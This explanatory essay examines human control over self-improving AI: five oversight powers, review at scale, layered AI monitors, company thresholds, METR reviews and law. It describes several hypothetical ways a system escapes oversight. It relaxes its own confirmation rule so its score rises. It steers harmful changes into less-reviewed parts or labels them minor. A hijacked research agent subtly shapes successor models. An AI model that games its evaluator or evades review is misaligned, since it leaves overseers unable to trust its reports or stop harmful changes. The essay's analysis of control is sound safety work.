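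Some researchers doubt that AI needs special controls in advance. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has compared AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe through many gradual improvements. The column replies that this method works only if danger appears gradually and people notice it in time, and that recursive self-improvement could undermine both conditions. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks are emerging. LeCun's view is easier to accept for the hospital's nightly tuning than for a system that designs its successor in a week.

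A system might eventually be better than people at judging every kind of change, and people would then lose something by keeping the decision. But they would need evidence that the system had become better, which they could get only by comparing its judgments with outcomes they had checked themselves. They would also need to be able to take the decision back if the evidence later changed.

### Five powers

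"Human control" covers at least five powers, and people can keep some while giving up others.

| Power | What people lose by delegating it | In the drug search |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | The choice of what counts as success | The search pursues confirmed pairs although the pharmacologists want fewer harmed patients |
| Owning the evaluator | An independent way to tell whether the system is succeeding | The search relaxes the rule for confirming a pair, and its score rises |
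| Approving changes | The chance to stop a bad change before it takes effect | A rewrite that ignores slow-acting harms goes straight into use |
| Approving the release of a successor | A check on the whole system, including changes that are harmful only in combination | A new search starts advising doctors before anyone has compared it with the old one |
| Controlling computing power, with the ability to stop and roll back | The means to enforce the other four | Engineers find a fault but can't switch the search off or restore an earlier version |

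Approving individual changes is different from approving the release that combines them. Suppose one rewrite lowers the threshold for suspicion, and another sends the strongest warnings directly to doctors. An engineer could reasonably accept each, but together they might send doctors hundreds of false alarms a day. Someone would discover this only by testing the complete new version.

The powers also depend on each other. An engineer who approves changes but doesn't own the evaluator sees only a claim such as "this version finds 14 more pairs", based on a test the system wrote. She can refuse the change, but has no good grounds to. Owning the evaluator therefore seems more important than approving each change. If the test is sound and the system can't alter it, people can safely skip many individual approvals, but even reviewing every change wouldn't make up for a corrupted test.

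Controlling computing power works even when nobody understands the changes. If the hospital gives the search 100 computer-hours a night and each draft takes half an hour to test, the search can test at most 200 drafts a night. But if it finds a way to test drafts ten times as fast, the same hours will cover 2,000, so the hospital would need to revise the limit on hours regularly or add a separate limit on drafts.

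To stop the system, engineers need more than a switch. They also need saved versions, a complete log and a way to cancel the system's passwords, all kept where the system can't change them. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents inside AI companies have the same access to code, data and models as a trusted employee. An attacker who took over one of these agents could subtly influence the company's future AI systems, even though people would still formally hold all five powers.

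For now, people at the leading companies still hold most of these powers. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's staff kept control of the training goals, basic design, computing power and final decisions for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that helped build itself. At Anthropic, people still chose the research problems and which findings went into the next model. People also supply the test environment and computing power for Hyperagents, which can edit its own improvement procedure. They face the most pressure to give up approving individual changes.

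### Does approval mean anything at speed?

Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents at a time were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month. Reviewing each one for a second would have taken about 278,000 hours, a month's work for roughly 1,850 full-time reviewers. Most of the decisions were probably trivial, such as opening a file, and few would have changed a model. Even so, no company could have a person properly review and approve each action.

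The number of agents may also grow quickly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that, within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

Reviewers of finished code have a milder version of the same problem. In July 2026, He et al. reported that pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, had reached 2.09 times their baseline among 802 developers. Suppose a reviewer used to spend ten hours a week on 20 pull requests, or 30 minutes on each. With 42 requests and the same ten hours, she would have about 14 minutes for each. Better tools may save her time, and the new requests may be smaller, so the count doesn't prove that reviews have got worse. Still, the increase helps explain why some people worry that engineers will rubber-stamp changes because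 the queue is long and the last hundred were fine.

Rare faults are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for objects such as tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Reading code is a different task, but reviewers who almost never find anything wrong probably have the same difficulty, so they could miss a larger share of an AI's faults as the AI improves and its faults become rarer.

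*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic considers the most likely future to be one in which AI keeps speeding up software work while people keep control of research and development. Keeping control could mean that staff really decide what to build, or only that they routinely approve what the AI proposes.

An organisation can test whether human approval stops harmful changes by planting faults. Airports test their screeners this way, inserting pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans. The hospital could add 50 harmful rewrites to the queue and count how many the engineers stop. If they stop 45, they probably catch between 78% and 97% of faults like these. If they stop only 10, the approval step does little to prevent such faults. The test can't measure how well they catch faults that nobody thought to plant.

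### Ways to spend limited attention

Suppose the drug search proposes 1,000 rewrites a week, ten of them harmful, and the engineers have 50 hours for review. A careful half-hour review catches 90% of harmful rewrites, and a three-minute glance catches 20%. In that time, the engineers can glance at all 1,000 rewrites or carefully review 100.

| Method | What people review | Harmful rewrites caught, out of ten |
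|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | All 1,000, for three minutes each | 2 |
| Random sampling | 100 chosen by lot, for half an hour each | 0.9 |
| Tiered review | The 100 that touch the most sensitive parts, including six of the harmful ones | 5.4 |
| AI-assisted review | The 100 that another AI finds most suspicious, including eight of the harmful ones | 7.2 |
| AI-assisted review with a shared blind spot | The 100 that another AI finds most suspicious, including none of the harmful ones | 0 |

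These numbers are invented, and the rankings would change if, for example, a quick glance caught half the faults. Requiring human approval for every change still does poorly under many assumptions, because reviewers give a spelling correction as much attention as a change to the evaluator.

Sampling catches the fewest faults in normal conditions, but it lets the hospital estimate how common they are. The engineers have a 61% chance of catching at least one of the ten faults in the first week and an 85% chance within two weeks. Once they catch one, they can pause the system and look for the rest. Sampling therefore works well when harm builds up slowly and the hospital can undo it, but badly when a single fault would be a disaster.

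Tiered review depends on knowing which parts of the system are sensitive. Changes to the evaluator, the approval code, the log and the warnings to doctors belong in the top tier. However, a system that learns from rejections might start making harmful changes in parts that get less review. If it also assigns the tiers, it can label a harmful change as minor.

AI-assisted review catches the most, and at Anthropic's volume some form of it is unavoidable. But the checking AI may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. The hospital could guard against this by using 20 of its 100 reviews for a random sample. If the checking AI misses every harmful rewrite, the sample has about an 18% chance each week of catching one, or 63% over five weeks. This is slow, but without the sample the engineers might never learn that the checking AI was failing.

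Anthropic combines several of these methods. Business Today reports that one automatic monitor screens every agent's actions before they happen, and that it blocked about 21,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks records afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers, or one for every 4.5 million decisions.

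A few people can look closely at 50 cases, so this arrangement is more believable than one in which staff claim to check everything. But the figures don't show how much both monitors miss. The rate of blocked decisions would be low if the agents behaved well, but also if the monitors were poor. Anthropic uses AI at a higher level too. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that its models pursue the wrong goals. Claude may notice errors that people overlooked, but it is hardly an independent judge.

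### Where people have proposed to draw the line

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the red lines in their statement was that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit covers an AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the three researchers Transformer cites as warning about self-improving AI.

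People could read this line in very different ways. It could mean that every improvement needs its own approval, in which case the hospital's search would not be allowed even to adjust its thresholds overnight. It could also mean that one approval can cover a whole programme of changes, so an official could sign once and let the system redesign itself for years. The word "assistance" seems to rule out the second reading, because it requires people to take part in the improvement as well as permit it, but the statement doesn't specify how large a part they must take.

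The column in Huxiu tries to avoid this problem by matching the rules to the system. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from how capable a model is and how much damage it could do, when the recursive loop itself needs regulating. It proposes five tiers:

| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research and development | No extra restrictions |
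| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, with compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | In principle, no unsupervised development, with the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

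The hospital's nightly tuning would fall in the second tier, and a search that writes its own new methods would probably fall in the third. Anthropic's research seems to fall between the third and fourth, depending on what counts as "most" of the process.

The column adds four "gates". One limits what a system may change or research by itself, and another controls its access to important resources. An evaluation gate separates proposing, making and judging a change, so that no single system does all three. A deployment gate requires people to approve every major change. These gates cover four of the five powers fairly well, but none covers who sets the objective. The column also proposes tamper-proof logs, prompt reports of anything abnormal, real access for outside examiners, named people who are responsible, and liability insurance that rises with the tier. It is one newspaper's proposal,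 with no legal force in China or elsewhere, and it would need an agency able to tell which tier a system is in.

The fourth tier could be difficult to apply because a regulator would need to know how much research the leading companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much the companies' models improve because of ideas that came from AI. Sarma and colleagues, who propose a taxonomy of activities related to self-improvement, find no systematic reporting on the first, and the companies don't regularly report the other two.

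The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on the same problem. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The institute writes on its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page that there is broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

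AI companies' own thresholds for self-improvement mostly concern speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model reaches "High" when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it becomes a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The thresholds may change, since Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the company is revising its rules.

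Anthropic's threshold is much lower: the company would cross it when AI assistance doubles the pace at which its models improve. If a generation used to take 20 weeks, it would take about ten at Anthropic's threshold and four at OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. METR's estimate of about twice the old pace is therefore close to Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

With a speed limit, nobody needs to decide whether a system is "really" improving itself. The limit applies equally to a company whose engineers use AI at every step and to a machine that rewrites itself. But it doesn't address who controls the system's evaluator. A slow system that controls its own evaluator could be more dangerous than a fast one whose evaluator is protected by people.

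### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

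In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

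Anthropic soon changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the change through the company's filings for its planned share sale. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the judgment uncertain. A day later, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's direction.

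The threshold is meant to give early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean that disaster is close. But the episode shows how hard it is to use a threshold when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose a company's estimate is 1.97 and the typical error is 0.3 in either direction. If errors follow a bell curve, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is already above the threshold of two. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of being over the threshold before it acts, it has to act when the estimate reaches about 1.5, well before it can be sure that it has crossed.

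Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time it reached the line, Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. These steps make it easier to stop a system and roll it back, but they don't give anyone outside the company a say in whether the next model goes ahead. Rodriguez also notes that each faster round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next one. If a company needs four weeks of tests, they take up a fifth of the time when a generation takes 20 weeks but four-fifths when it takes five, and the company will be under much more pressure to shorten them.

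The company also sets the threshold. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy. Companies may have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but outside critics can't easily tell whether the new one is a better measure or just more convenient for the company.

### How independent is the outside check?

METR gives the public a second opinion, but the terms of its reviews have varied. For the October review of a different part of the August report, METR saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions. For the November assessment, METR saw far more and kept control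 of its conclusions. When Anthropic used its right to redact, METR could only disclose this and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Outside review has nevertheless had some effect. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to update the public version. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might have crossed the line, and within a week Anthropic announced that it had. Outsiders can't know whether the review caused that decision.

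In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that AI leads. Reuters's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (October 2026) suggests this has started. Embedded evaluators could see whether staff actually review changes. They would still hold none of the five powers, because they could report that a successor looks unsafe but couldn't stop its release.

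### What is binding?

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get a public authority's consent before its AI improves itself, though several laws address part of the problem.

The EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of large-scale risk. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks and to report serious incidents. These duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally to build its successor.

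California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, which gives a company's own thresholds some legal weight. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

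Medicine has a more direct precedent. Since 2022, American law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. For AI software, the plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, though changes outside the plan may need a new application. The hospital's drug search might not count as a medical device, but it could work under similar terms. People would approve the limits and the test once, and the system could then adjust itself within those limits. This would protect the objective and the evaluator without requiring people to approve every change. It works only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand, which excludes the most inventive kinds of self-improvement.

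Under securities law, a company that makes a materially false statement in a prospectus can be liable to investors who relied on it. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to be accurate about whether it has met its threshold, but no legal duty to slow down once it has.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump and promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord fits the administration's general approach, which ETV Bharat describes as encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety.

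Calls for a slowdown bind nobody either. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed with it. Nvidia could still sign the White House accord, because controls and auditors don't limit how fast companies may develop AI. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" is also a non-binding appeal.

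Huang's opposition matters because Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, and control over computing power is the easiest of the five powers to exercise from outside. Trump's opposition matters more because a limit on every American developer would almost certainly require federal action. Without such a limit, a company that slows down alone faces the competitive loss described earlier.

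The METR report has made some people want much stronger measures. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz considers very rapid progress in 2027 a realistic possibility but warns against expecting it. He supports a more modest suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence it withheld. A subpoena would let elected officials judge for themselves how fast the loop is running, but they would need a new law to stop it.
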